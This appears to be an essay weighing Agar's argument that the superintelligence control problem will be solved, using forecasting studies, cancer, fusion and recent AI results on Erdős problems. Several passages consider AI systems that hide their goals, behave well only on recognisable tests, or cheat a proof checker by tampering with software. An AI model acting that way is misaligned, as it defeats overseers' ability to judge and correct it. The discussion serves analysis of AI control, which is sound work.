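The first class contains problems nobody can solve yet but we should expect somebody to solve. Agar's first example is how to make more powerful computers. Nobody knows how to build the best computer of ten years from now, or companies would already be building it. But computers have grown more powerful for decades, roughly in line with Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), and engineers have well-supported ideas about where the next gains will come from. His other example is the range of electric cars. In 2015 the best of them, a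 version of the Tesla Model S, had a range of 435 kilometres. Agar supposes that in January 2016 nobody can make a battery that takes a car more than 600 kilometres. He would still expect one, because battery designers need only continue the kind of work they already do.

Agar's example of the second class is fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous. If travelling back in time breaks no law of physics, somebody might discover how to do it and how to bring the animal home. But no technology is developing in that direction, and our ideas about how to do it are too vague to guide anyone, so Agar remarks that it would be odd to start building cages for the animal.

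The distinction matters because if we rationally expect a solution, we can make plans that depend on it. A city planner can place charging stations to suit cars with a longer range than today's, and a cancer researcher whose computer is too slow for her data can look forward to a faster one.

Agar doesn't list his criteria, but his discussion suggests four marks of a problem that will yield to work:

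1. An existing trend points towards a solution.
2. We can describe the solution in enough detail to know roughly how to look for it.
3. We know of no physical law that forbids it, and it seems unlikely that there is one.
4. We understand the problem well enough to believe that people are clever enough to solve it.

He hedges the first two with "may" and "sometimes", so he presumably doesn't require all four. Fetching the Tyrannosaurus has the third mark, since he supposes for the sake of argument that physics allows it, yet he still puts it in the second class. The first two marks must therefore mostly determine which class a problem belongs to. He also accepts that the marks don't guarantee a solution. An undiscovered law might stop us, or a seemingly simple solution might prove too complex for any human mind.

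His two favourable examples are unusually easy. In each, we want more of something that has already been increasing. Any improvement would confirm the forecast about computers, and an increase of about 38 per cent would confirm the one about the battery. Small gains are also useful, since a car that goes 20 kilometres further is slightly better. But slightly better control of a superintelligence may make us no safer if what remains outside our control is enough to kill us. A mistake about batteries would also do far less harm than a mistake about superintelligence, because it would only put some charging stations in the wrong places.

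None of this puts the control problem in the same class as the Tyrannosaurus. But two classes are too few, because many problems have some trend towards a solution and some promising ideas, yet decades of work on them have had mixed results.

### Three rules for technological fixes

The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson proposed a finer test in *Nature* in December 2008. They compared two goals that societies value and have researched heavily, preventing disease and teaching children to read. Vaccines have been a great success. No method of teaching reading has stayed dominant for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out the three rules they drew from this contrast.

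Their first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that links the problem to its solution. A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even when the health service that delivers it is badly run. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, contrasts vaccines, which work everywhere, with teaching children to read, where the best method depends heavily on the context.

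The second rule is that people must be able to judge the effects by fairly unambiguous criteria. Vaccines have had opponents from the start, on moral and practical grounds. But their effectiveness is hard to deny, so doctors, parents, insurers and regulators have been able to coordinate without first settling every disagreement.

The third rule is that research is most likely to be decisive when it improves an existing standardised technical core. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom more than two centuries ago, and researchers have been building on it since. Studies of how children learn may be excellent science and still not provide a comparable core to improve.

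Sarewitz and Nelson say that when a problem fails their rules, funders should treat research on it as exploration, which may succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failing. Agar's scheme lacks this useful verdict. We would fund the research but not yet make plans that depend on its success.

The reasoning behind the rules is in Nelson's earlier work on why some kinds of know-how advance faster than others. *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) argues that practice and understanding develop together, and that strong science helps inventors in two ways. It shows them which paths are promising before they set out, and it gives them cheap ways to test an idea without building the full-scale version, such as wind tunnels, pilot plants and computer models. Where the science is weak, practice can still improve if people can try variations, tell which ones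 worked and copy them. Where they can do none of this well, they make little progress, and Nelson suspects that education and business management are in this position. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) again contrasts education with the great advances against disease.

In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) conclude that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Their counterexample is the invention of the electric battery. Alessandro Volta had no body of theory to guide him and no technical core to improve, and his first results came by coincidence. So a problem can fail at least two of the rules and still be solved. Almudi and colleagues also apply the rules to nineteenth-century dyes, and find that synthetic dyes satisfied all three while the traditional plant and insect dyes did badly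 on them. This is weak support for the rules, since they already knew which dyes had succeeded.

Sarewitz and Nelson themselves applied the rules more boldly. According to Hill, they concluded that climate research should concentrate on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Solar power has since become far cheaper, so a poor result on the rules is not a good reason to give up on a technology.

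### Why solvability gives no date

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that anything the laws of physics do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. If he is right, and no law forbids a controlled superintelligence, then people can learn how to build one.

However, Deutsch's principle doesn't help us distinguish the battery problem from the dinosaur problem. If physics permits time travel, the Tyrannosaurus is achievable too. The principle implies that the right knowledge would be enough, but not whether anyone will acquire it in ten years or ten thousand. This is consistent with Deutsch's argument that nobody can foresee the content of future discoveries.

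In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one where it must turn at every prime-numbered junction, because rats have no concept of a prime. Chomsky suggests that people, as biological creatures, probably have limits of the same kind. Deutsch disagrees. He thinks people can in principle understand anything that can be understood.

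Chomsky's distinction is close to Agar's fourth mark, and it matters a good deal if the control problem is a mystery. But we have no way to tell a mystery from an unsolved problem, because both look the same to the people who are stuck. Even a problem well within human powers can take a very long time to solve. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. If the control problem is like that, it would be a problem in Chomsky's sense and soluble in Deutsch's, but a superintelligence might still arrive centuries before the solution.

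We therefore can't use either idea to decide whether to delay AI research, because that decision depends on when a solution will come. A trend or an existing technology that people are improving gives at least some information about timing.

### Scoring four problems

The table below scores four problems against Agar's four marks and Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules. "High" means the problem clearly meets the criterion, and "low" means it clearly doesn't. The control problem is scored in its least demanding version, which is keeping the risk of catastrophe tolerable. The scores are judgements, and the table indicates which ones informed people dispute.

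| Criterion | Longer-range car batteries | Fetching a live Tyrannosaurus | Teaching reading better | Control problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trend points towards a solution | High. Designers keep extending the range. | Low. There is nothing to extend. | Low. A century of research shows no clear gain. | Medium (disputed). AI improves steadily, but control may not improve with it. |
| We can describe the solution | High. It is a battery that stores more energy for its weight. | Low. Ideas about it are extremely vague. | Medium. Many methods exist, and experts disagree about them. | Medium (disputed). Agar describes a way of working, but nobody can describe the finished system. |
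| No known law forbids it | High. No known law rules out 600 kilometres. | Medium (disputed). Agar assumes this for argument's sake. | High. Good teachers already succeed with many children. | High (disputed). No known proof excludes a tolerable risk. |
| It seems within human understanding | High. The chemistry is well understood. | Low. Nobody knows enough to say. | Medium. Teachers often succeed without an agreed theory of why. | Medium (disputed). People can study simpler systems first, but the last one will outthink them. |
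| The technology embodies cause and effect | High. More stored energy takes any car further. | Low. There is no technology. | Low. Results depend on the teacher, the child and the school. | Medium (disputed). Good goals would remove much of the danger, but nobody can reliably install them. |
| We can judge the effects | High. Anyone can measure kilometres per charge. | High. The cage is either empty or occupied. | Medium (disputed). Tests exist, but they have not settled which method is best. | Low (disputed). A safe system and one that is biding its time may behave alike. |
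| Research improves an existing core | High. Designers start from a working cell. | Low. There is no core. | Low. No standard method has lasted. | Medium (disputed). Developers can correct present systems, but their methods may not carry over. |

Batteries score well on every row, and nobody disputes those scores. The Tyrannosaurus scores low on five rows and medium on one, but perfectly on the sixth row, which shows that a problem can have a clear test of success that nobody knows how to pass. Teaching reading better would break no physical law, and many teachers already do it well. Reading has still resisted systematic improvement, so a problem that looks ordinary can stay unsolved for a century.

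The control problem is more like the reading example than the Tyrannosaurus example. Every score in the control problem's column is open to dispute, but the impossibility proofs give little reason to lower its score in the third row.

Agar would score it much higher because he models the solution on bringing up children. Any human child could in principle become a murderer, and parents respond by watching for bad behaviour and correcting it. Agar proposes that we educate AI systems in the same way, taking up Alan Turing's suggestion that engineers build a machine like a child's mind and then teach it. But the comparison counts against his optimism, because education is Nelson's standard example of know-how that hardly advances.

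Agar has a good answer, which is that programmers will be able to rewrite the offending lines of a machine's code, whereas parents and psychologists can't do this to a teenager's brain. If so, the control problem's fifth score should be high, because programmers can act directly on the cause and teachers of reading can't. But the answer assumes that there are offending lines to find. If a system acquires its goals through training, and they are spread across a network that nobody can read, its engineers are in much the same position as teachers. They can choose the training tasks and measure the results, but they have to guess what the system has really learned.

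The last row raises a different doubt, because a technology's score depends on the job it is assessed for. Almudi and colleagues also assessed batteries for storing a whole power grid's electricity, and scored them only medium on all three rules. The chemistry was sound and the core was standard, but they thought the battery would have to be impossibly large. Power companies have since built many grid batteries, so that pessimism looks overdone. Even so, the methods that developers use to correct a chatbot might deserve a high score for chatbots and a low one for a superintelligence.

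### How much depends on one score

Almudi and colleagues also give a formula for combining the three rules. They turn low, medium and high into *p* = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A cautious decision-maker then converts each *p* into a degree of confidence, *g*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which gives about 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The curve rises slowly at first, so weak evidence adds very little confidence. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three confidences, so a complete failure on one rule reduces it to zero, however well the technology does on the others. In their examples, they back any technology that scores at least 0.5.

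On this formula, synthetic dyes score 0.90, traditional dyes 0.18 and grid batteries exactly 0.50. The control problem, with the scores in the table (medium, low, medium), gets 0.30, which falls short. Almudi and colleagues offer a second curve for people who are desperate for a solution and so need less persuading. The control problem gets 0.48 on that curve, which also falls short.

Suppose Agar is right that bad goals will become apparent early, in clumsy systems. We could then judge the effects of our corrections fairly well, and the sixth score would rise from low to high. That change alone gives the control problem 0.61 on the cautious curve and 0.70 on the other, so it passes on both. If Agar is also right about the other two rules, the problem scores 0.90, the same as synthetic dyes.

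These figures are not probabilities, so 0.30 does not mean a 30 per cent chance of success. The values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the threshold are all arbitrary. But the exercise does show where the disagreement lies. If someone is unsure about cause and effect, and about whether present methods will carry over, the side they take should still depend on whether they think we can tell a safe system from one that only appears safe.

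### Whether control has a trend of its own

Agar writes that "the same technological trends that generate the problem solve it." He means that machines gradually gain agency, the ability to make plans about the world and carry them out. Even if he is right about this, it is a trend in what AI systems can do, and not obviously a trend in our ability to control them.

In his other examples, such as battery range, what we want has already been increasing. With AI, capability has been increasing, but we want reliable goals in a system far more capable than we are. Expecting reliable goals because capability is rising is rather like expecting electric cars to go further because their top speed keeps improving. The two might be connected, but somebody has to show that they are.

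Agar's reason to expect a solution is that if agency arrives gradually, programmers get many chances to find and fix faults. This is a respectable argument, and Nelson's work gives it some support. He thinks people can improve a technology by trial and error even when they understand it poorly, as they did in the early history of vaccines. But he also thinks inventors have to use a design to find out whether it is satisfactory, because wind tunnels and models take them only part of the way. Aircraft designers can do this because a failed aircraft does not prevent them from building another. Bostrom fears that the first real test of a superintelligence will also be the last. Gradual progress therefore supports Agar's argument only if we can learn what we need to know about sophisticated systems from trials on clumsy ones.

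Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that a more intelligent system would tend to be more ethical. The argument begins with the difficulty of specifying any complex goal in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open such questions as whether staples count, or whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts when it could never hold paper. Nobody could settle all such questions beforehand, so a superintelligence would have to learn its final goal. Bostrom agrees that it would have to learn any goal as complex as ours.

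But learning a final goal is a puzzling idea. Learning means getting closer to some standard, and if a system corrects its goal to fit a deeper standard, then that standard was its real goal all along. Petersen proposes coherence, the mutual fit of a system's goals and beliefs, as a standard that is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself. He then argues that a superintelligence would hold certain beliefs that, together with coherence, would make it behave ethically. As a first step, he tries to show that some strange goals are incoherent. A person who never cares about pain on future Tuesdays will book a painful operation for a Tuesday, knowing that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel. Her goals now conflict with the goals she knows she will have later, and a well-organised mind would not have this conflict.

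If Petersen were right, progress in capability would itself bring progress in control, which is the trend Agar needs. But the example shows at most that a coherent agent must cooperate with its own future selves, which a consistent egoist also does. Petersen reports the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula might aim to maximise suffering. Petersen's answer depends on the extra beliefs, and it is hard to be confident that every superintelligence would have them. He presents the argument as devil's advocacy, to show that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows, and it may well show that. Even so, an argument of this kind cannot substitute for a measured trend.

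Such a measurement would show that harmful or disobedient behaviour becomes rarer as systems become more capable, on tests that the systems cannot recognise as tests. That would be a trend in control, comparable to kilometres per charge. If the behaviour became rarer only on tests that the systems recognised, the score on the first row should go down.

### The effort behind an expectation

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a talk Bostrom gave to AI researchers at the Royal Society in London in 2015. A man in the audience objected that people can't control even basic computer worms, and said that we would be able to work with a future AI, or for it, but not necessarily contain it. Bostrom replied that he was a little frustrated. He said that some people think the problem is probably hopeless, that others think it is so easy that it will be solved automatically, and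 that both views imply "we don't have to make any effort now."

Agar doesn't think the problem is easy, but he does expect ordinary progress in AI to solve it, so the remark has some force against him. His own examples show where it applies. The city planner and the cancer researcher can rely on better batteries and faster computers because engineers elsewhere are working hard to produce them. A battery designer can't reason in the same way. If every designer stopped working because they expected longer range, the planner's expectation would no longer be rational.

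Suppose a problem has a 90 per cent chance of being solved if people keep working on it and a 20 per cent chance if they stop. A forecaster who assumes the work will continue will announce a 90 per cent chance. If there is an even chance that announcing this leads people to stop, the true figure is the average of 90 and 20, or 55 per cent.

Batteries are fairly safe from this danger, because drivers pay for range and a company that stops improving it will lose customers. Control has some similar protection, since nobody wants to buy a floor-cleaning robot that rams people, to use one of Agar's examples. But customers reward companies for fixing faults they can see, and give them much less reason to work on a fault that might appear only once, in a system more powerful than any now on sale.

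Agar partly recognises the point. He says that we should take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, and that it is good that some people are concerned about it, just as it is good that some people worry about an invasion from space. But he calls such concerns "somewhat eccentric." Nobody relying on battery designers for a longer-range car would describe their concerns that way. If the grounds for expecting a solution include the work of people who take the danger seriously, the advice not to worry applies to everyone except those people.

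That leaves open how many of them there should be. Petersen quotes Bostrom's remark with approval and agrees that the problem deserves serious attention now. But he adds that some philanthropists have moved money to AI safety that would otherwise have saved people from starvation, and that too much caution could postpone a friendly superintelligence that might help end famine and cancer.

Hackaday's *Anti-Gravity, Time Travel, And Teleportation* reports the mathematician Richard Hamming's advice not to waste time on problems you have no way to attack, such as time travel, however lucrative a solution would be. Hamming and Agar would sort many problems the same way, but they draw different lessons from the result. For Hamming, having a way to attack an important problem is a reason to start work on it. So even if Agar is right that the control problem will be solved, more people should be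 working on it, and they can do so whether or not anyone delays the rest of AI research.

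## Comparing the record of past unsolved problems

People have often had to decide whether to count on a solution that nobody had found yet, and in many cases we now know whether they were right. This record can help us judge how much confidence a promising trend deserves, but it can also mislead us, because we remember some cases better than others and choose which ones to compare.

### How Agar's examples turned out

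Agar published his paper in early 2016, so his examples are old enough to check. The US Environmental Protection Agency rated the best electric car of 2015 at 435 kilometres on a charge, and Agar expected battery designers to get a car past 600. The agency rated a version of Tesla's Model S at 647 kilometres (402 miles) in 2020 and a version of the Lucid Air at 837 kilometres (520 miles) in 2021, nearly twice the 2015 figure.

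Bigger batteries explain only about half of this gain. The Lucid's battery stores about 118 kilowatt-hours, 39 per cent more than the older Tesla's 85 or so. The rest came from using less energy per kilometre. So engineers reached the goal partly in a way that Agar hadn't mentioned, which is a point in favour of optimists.

He predicted that the most powerful computers would be more powerful in ten years. When he wrote, the fastest machine on the public Top500 ranking was China's Tianhe-2, at about 34 quadrillion calculations a second. By November 2024 it was El Capitan in California, at about 1.7 quintillion, which is about fifty times as fast.

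Nobody has brought back a Tyrannosaurus either, so all three of Agar's forecasts were right. That is weak evidence for trusting trends, because he chose these cases for their clarity, and the forecast about computers could have failed only if progress had stopped altogether. To find out how reliable trends are in general, we need a list of technologies that nobody picked to illustrate a point.

### How far to trust a trend

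Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, came close to providing one. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, mostly by taking whatever data they could find. For each of the 53 they kept, they picked past dates, forecast later costs from the five yearly changes before each date, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

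Their model is a version of Moore's law with random shocks. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost, then *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ, where μ is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is that year's shock. Shocks are permanent, because each year's cost starts from the previous year's. In the simplest version of the model, if the trend is estimated from *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to τ + τ²/*m*. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated trend, which has a larger effect the further ahead the forecast goes.

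When a forecast is based on five yearly changes, its typical error is five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead, and about nine times as large twenty years ahead. With 33 yearly changes, the number Farmer and Lafond had for solar panels, the error ten years ahead is only about 3.6 times the error one year ahead.

The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were larger overall. To match their size, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that good and bad years tend to come in runs. They found some sign that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years, but they had few technologies left to test at that range.

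Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels is an example of a rational expectation expressed in numbers. The cost of panels had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980, and they expected it to keep falling at that rate. They gave a probability of about 5 per cent that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Agar could fairly claim that their results support his first mark of a soluble problem, which is that an existing trend points towards a solution.

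But Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they left out 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. One of these was nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They judged significance from the whole record, which a forecaster in the early years of nuclear power would not have had. American experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades. So the study supports the claim that improving technologies tend to keep improving, but it cannot show how often a promising new technology becomes one of them.

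All 66 records also track the cost of something people already knew how to make, so none of the forecasts was about achieving something for the first time. For the control problem, we have no long series of measurements and no first success on which to base a forecast.

Technologies also improve at very different speeds, and McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) offer an explanation in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. They model a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. An inventor changes a part at random, which also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it, and keeps the change only if the total cost of the affected parts falls. When each change affects many parts, it is unlikely to lower the total, because savings on some parts have to outweigh increases on others.

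McNerney and colleagues show that, in the long run, cost falls in proportion to *t* raised to the power −1/(γ*d*), where *t* is the number of attempts so far, *d* is the number of parts that each change affects, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. To halve the cost, inventors must multiply the number of attempts by 2 to the power γ*d*. If γ is 1, they need twice as many attempts when each change affects only one part, eight times as many when it affects three, and about a thousand times as many when it affects ten. The total number of parts does not affect this long-run rate.

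In most real designs, some parts are more interconnected than others. The part that is hardest to improve eventually limits how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such part, progress comes in rare jumps separated by long periods of little change, so a forecaster who looks during one of those periods will learn very little from the recent trend.

McNerney and colleagues were modelling costs, so their model applies to AI only by analogy. If correcting one behaviour of a neural network disturbs many others, the analogy suggests that correction will get slow. They also assume that an inventor can discard a bad change and lose only the attempt, which Bostrom doubts in the case of a superintelligence.

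### Cancer and fusion

In 1971 President Nixon launched what became known as the War on Cancer. According to *How to Think about Progress* (Agar, Whatley and Weijers, 2024), cancer researchers in the early 1970s were so confident in new chemotherapies that they expected to defeat the disease within five years.

They had some reason for hope. In the 1940s the American physician Sidney Farber had used a new class of drugs to produce unprecedented but temporary remissions in leukaemia patients. In a 2020 essay for Project Syndicate, Agar describes a similar episode from the 1990s, when Judah Folkman discovered that certain drugs could cut off a tumour's blood supply. James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, predicted that Folkman would cure cancer in two years. Two years later Watson admitted he had been wrong and predicted that Folkman would do it in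 another two. The main result so far is a drug that modestly extends some patients' lives at great expense.

Agar and colleagues say that chemotherapies have barely reduced overall cancer mortality. Agar's 2020 essay was more positive, suggesting that the scientists of 1971 would see vast improvements in today's statistics. The essay is closer to the truth about cancer as a whole. In the United States, the age-adjusted cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since its peak in 1991, although much of that is because people smoke less and doctors find tumours earlier. But nobody has produced the general cure that optimists expected in 1971.

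Agar attributes the failure to the cells that survive treatment. Doctors can already kill most of the cells in many tumours, but the survivors resist the treatment and multiply. Killing 99 per cent of the cells is therefore quite unlike killing 99 per cent of an enemy army. A safety method that removed 99 per cent of a system's dangerous tendencies might have the same weakness if the remaining 1 per cent were tendencies the method could not detect.

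Fusion power is a harder case for Agar, because it seems to have all four of his marks. Experimental reactors improved greatly over several decades. Physicists understand the physics well and can describe in detail what they want. The sun runs on fusion, so no law of nature forbids it. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades.

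More than seventy years later, no fusion plant sells electricity. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California finally got 3.15 megajoules of energy out of a fuel pellet, more than the 2.05 megajoules its lasers had delivered to the pellet, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. The managers of ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, once planned to start it in 2016 and now plan to begin research in 2034. Agar and colleagues mention a venture capital firm that expects commercial plants by the 2030s.

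Bhabha may well have been right that people would solve the problem but badly wrong about when. A battery designer can test a small cell in a laboratory and sell a slightly better one, but a fusion reactor that produces nearly enough energy is no use to a power company, and building the next one can take more than a decade. So even a problem with all four of Agar's marks can take several times longer than well-informed people expect, especially when each trial is slow and a partial success has no use.

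### Horizon bias

Agar and colleagues call mistakes like these horizon bias, and they trace it to selective memory. People remember that science eradicated smallpox and put people on the moon, but few remember what earlier enthusiasts promised and failed to deliver. Schoolchildren learn about the inventions that worked. Agar and colleagues compare us to gamblers who play for a mystery prize, imagine a Porsche, win a free steak, then forget about the Porsche and play again.

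A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose people have had 100 great hopes for technology and 30 came true. We remember 27 of the successes but only 7 of the 70 disappointments. Since 27 of the 34 hopes we remember came true, the success rate seems to be 79 per cent when it is actually 30 per cent.

A sceptic who lists famous disappointments such as cancer, fusion and flying cars is also selecting cases from memory. A fair count would need a list of forecasts that somebody drew up before knowing the results.

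A list of past problems could never include a failure that killed everyone, the kind that worries Bostrom most, because nobody would be left to record it. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it will survive the next problem.

Horizon bias may count against what Agar wrote in 2016. In the Project Syndicate interview *Nicholas Agar Says More…*, he describes how people fall for an exciting vision of the future. None of the steps towards it is impossible, and somebody has described every step in "scientific detail." These features closely resemble two of the marks he had used to recognise a soluble problem, that we can describe the solution in some detail and that no known law forbids it. On his later view, a problem can have both marks and people can still be wrong to expect a solution soon.

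His fourth mark, that people are clever enough to find the solution, also poses a problem for his argument. In the essay on cancer, Agar quotes the chemist Leslie Orgel's rule that evolution is cleverer than we are, and gives this as a reason not to expect a cure soon. A superintelligence would be cleverer than we are by definition. Agar would presumably reply, as he did in 2016, that we will correct AI systems while they are still clumsy. But then his case would depend entirely on that reply, and his general marks would add very little to it.

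Agar can reply that horizon bias is a mistake about timing, and that in 2016 he gave no date for a solution to the control problem. But his argument needs the solution to arrive before an unfriendly superintelligence does, so timing still matters. He could add that the charge applies equally to Bostrom. The route from human-level AI through an intelligence explosion to superintelligence is also an imagined future in which no step is known to be impossible and Bostrom has described each one in detail. I think this reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the solution will come first, because pushing back our estimates for both the danger and the solution doesn't tell us their order.

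Horizon bias also applies to the benefits we expect from AI. One benefit Agar cited in 2016 was CanceRx, a program imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos that would learn from patients' records how to treat each cancer. Agar said it would not produce a single final cure, but the record of cancer forecasts is still a reason not to assume that such benefits will arrive soon.

### How long mathematical problems stay open

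Mathematics has better records than most fields because people know when a conjecture was posed and when it was settled. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020), published by the research group AI Impacts, reports on conjectures that the group's researchers found on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. The study used a standard statistical method that includes conjectures still open, counting one that has been open for 80 years, for example, as having lasted at least 80 years.

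The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, a conjecture has about a 6 per cent chance of being resolved within ten years, 11 per cent within twenty and 26 per cent within fifty. Its age doesn't affect these chances, so a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved in the next decade as one posed yesterday.

Bergal warns that the sample may be biased. Some conjectures may be famous because they were hard, which would make the estimated half-life too long. People may also have forgotten old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make it too short. She suggests using the estimate as a starting point for theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones. Someone who treated the control problem like a famous conjecture would give it about one chance in nine of being solved within twenty years,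 which is far lower than Agar's argument requires.

In 2026, however, mathematical problems began to fall much faster.

### Open problems that AI systems have solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed well over a thousand problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues them on a website, and people have used them to test whether AI systems can do original mathematics.

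The first announcements that AI had solved open Erdős problems were mistaken. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At Christmas two young enthusiasts announced that an AI system had solved another. A few hours later, somebody pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

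The later results were real. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal without hesitation. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems.

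The results OpenAI announced were a selection. One of its researchers acknowledged that its model had failed on other major problems, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company did not disclose how many. Selective memory also leaves out failures, but these failures never became public. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not."

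In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to fix this by choosing the problems in advance and reporting every result. Bloom picked 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he considered especially hard and interesting. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system got one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

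Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, gives the first results, from 1 September, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more when Epoch AI gave it further attempts with larger budgets. Most of the remaining conjectures got two to five attempts, all unsuccessful. By 29 October, the total solved by anyone, using any method, was 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs.

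| Attempts on the 68 conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|
| Four other AI models, one attempt each, $300 limit | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each, $300 limit | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts, over $220,000 in total | 5 |
| Anybody, by any means, by 29 October 2026 | 17 |

Seventeen is a quarter of the list, and these were resolved within about three months. With a half-life of 117 years, a quarter of a set of conjectures should take nearly fifty years to resolve. The two sets differ, and Bloom's list is weighted towards the areas of mathematics that suit AI systems best, but the choice of problems alone can't explain a gap that large. A forecaster who trusted the historical rate would have been far too pessimistic, because that rate was based on people working without these tools.

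The figure of 17 can't be used to calculate AI's success rate, because Epoch AI counts solutions from outside its own tests without knowing how many attempts failed. The fixed-budget result is better for this purpose. Two of 68 attempts succeeded, at a cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom reasonably call modest for an important open problem.

### When nobody can easily check the answer

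These results seem to support Agar's view that progress in AI will solve the control problem. AI systems that can settle questions mathematicians couldn't answer for decades might also solve this one, though much depends on how people check the answers.

Once a proof is in Lean, nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. Adamczewski and Bloom assumed that a model might cheat, for example by tampering with its copy of the software or proving a slightly different theorem with the same name. Their checker runs in a separate environment, compares the theorem with a trusted copy and checks the whole proof from scratch. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, but that is far easier than finding the proof.

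Proofs are harder to verify without such a checker. *First Proof*, a separate test that used proofs in ordinary language, needed thirty expert referees for 39 submissions. OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will ever read. Translating a proof into Lean can solve this problem, but the translation can be very long. The 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 1.2 million lines in Lean.

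The control problem is worse off than any of these, because nobody has written down a precise statement of what a solution must achieve. If an AI system proposed a method for giving a superintelligence good goals, we would have to judge the argument ourselves or test the method on weaker systems, because we would have no checker to run the proposal through. If we did not already trust that system, its fluency would be no reassurance. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it, and the same may well be true of control.

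AI progress should help most with the parts of the control problem that people can state precisely, such as proving that a given network never produces a certain kind of output. For those parts, the recent mathematical record is much better evidence than the old half-life, but it gives little reason to expect equally fast progress on the rest.

### Choosing what to compare it with

Statisticians call the past cases we use to judge a new one its *reference class*. Most disagreements about the record are about which reference class to use, because the control problem resembles several kinds of past problem and each kind supports a different conclusion.

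If making a superintelligence friendly is like improving batteries, Agar is right and delaying AI research would be a mistake. But the comparison is weakest on detecting failures and recovering from them, where the stakes are highest. Drivers notice when a battery has a short range, and they can call for help if it runs out. An unfriendly superintelligence might hide its goals until it was too late to stop it.

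Comparing the safety problem with cancer suggests that decades of work would bring useful progress but no complete solution. This would weaken Agar's argument, since partial control of a superintelligence may not be enough. It would also give little support to delay. If fifty years of well-funded work might leave the problem unsolved, a pause of five or ten years would probably be too short.

Computer security lies somewhere in between. In 1988 a single program, the Morris worm, disabled a substantial part of the early internet. Programmers have been closing security holes ever since, and attackers keep finding new ones. The problem remains unsolved, yet most of us bank online, because the losses are usually small enough to bear and engineers can repair the damage. This record is encouraging if the control problem is to keep the risk tolerable from systems that can do only limited harm. But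 security engineers learn mainly from breaches, so their field is a poor model if the first serious breach could leave no chance to recover.

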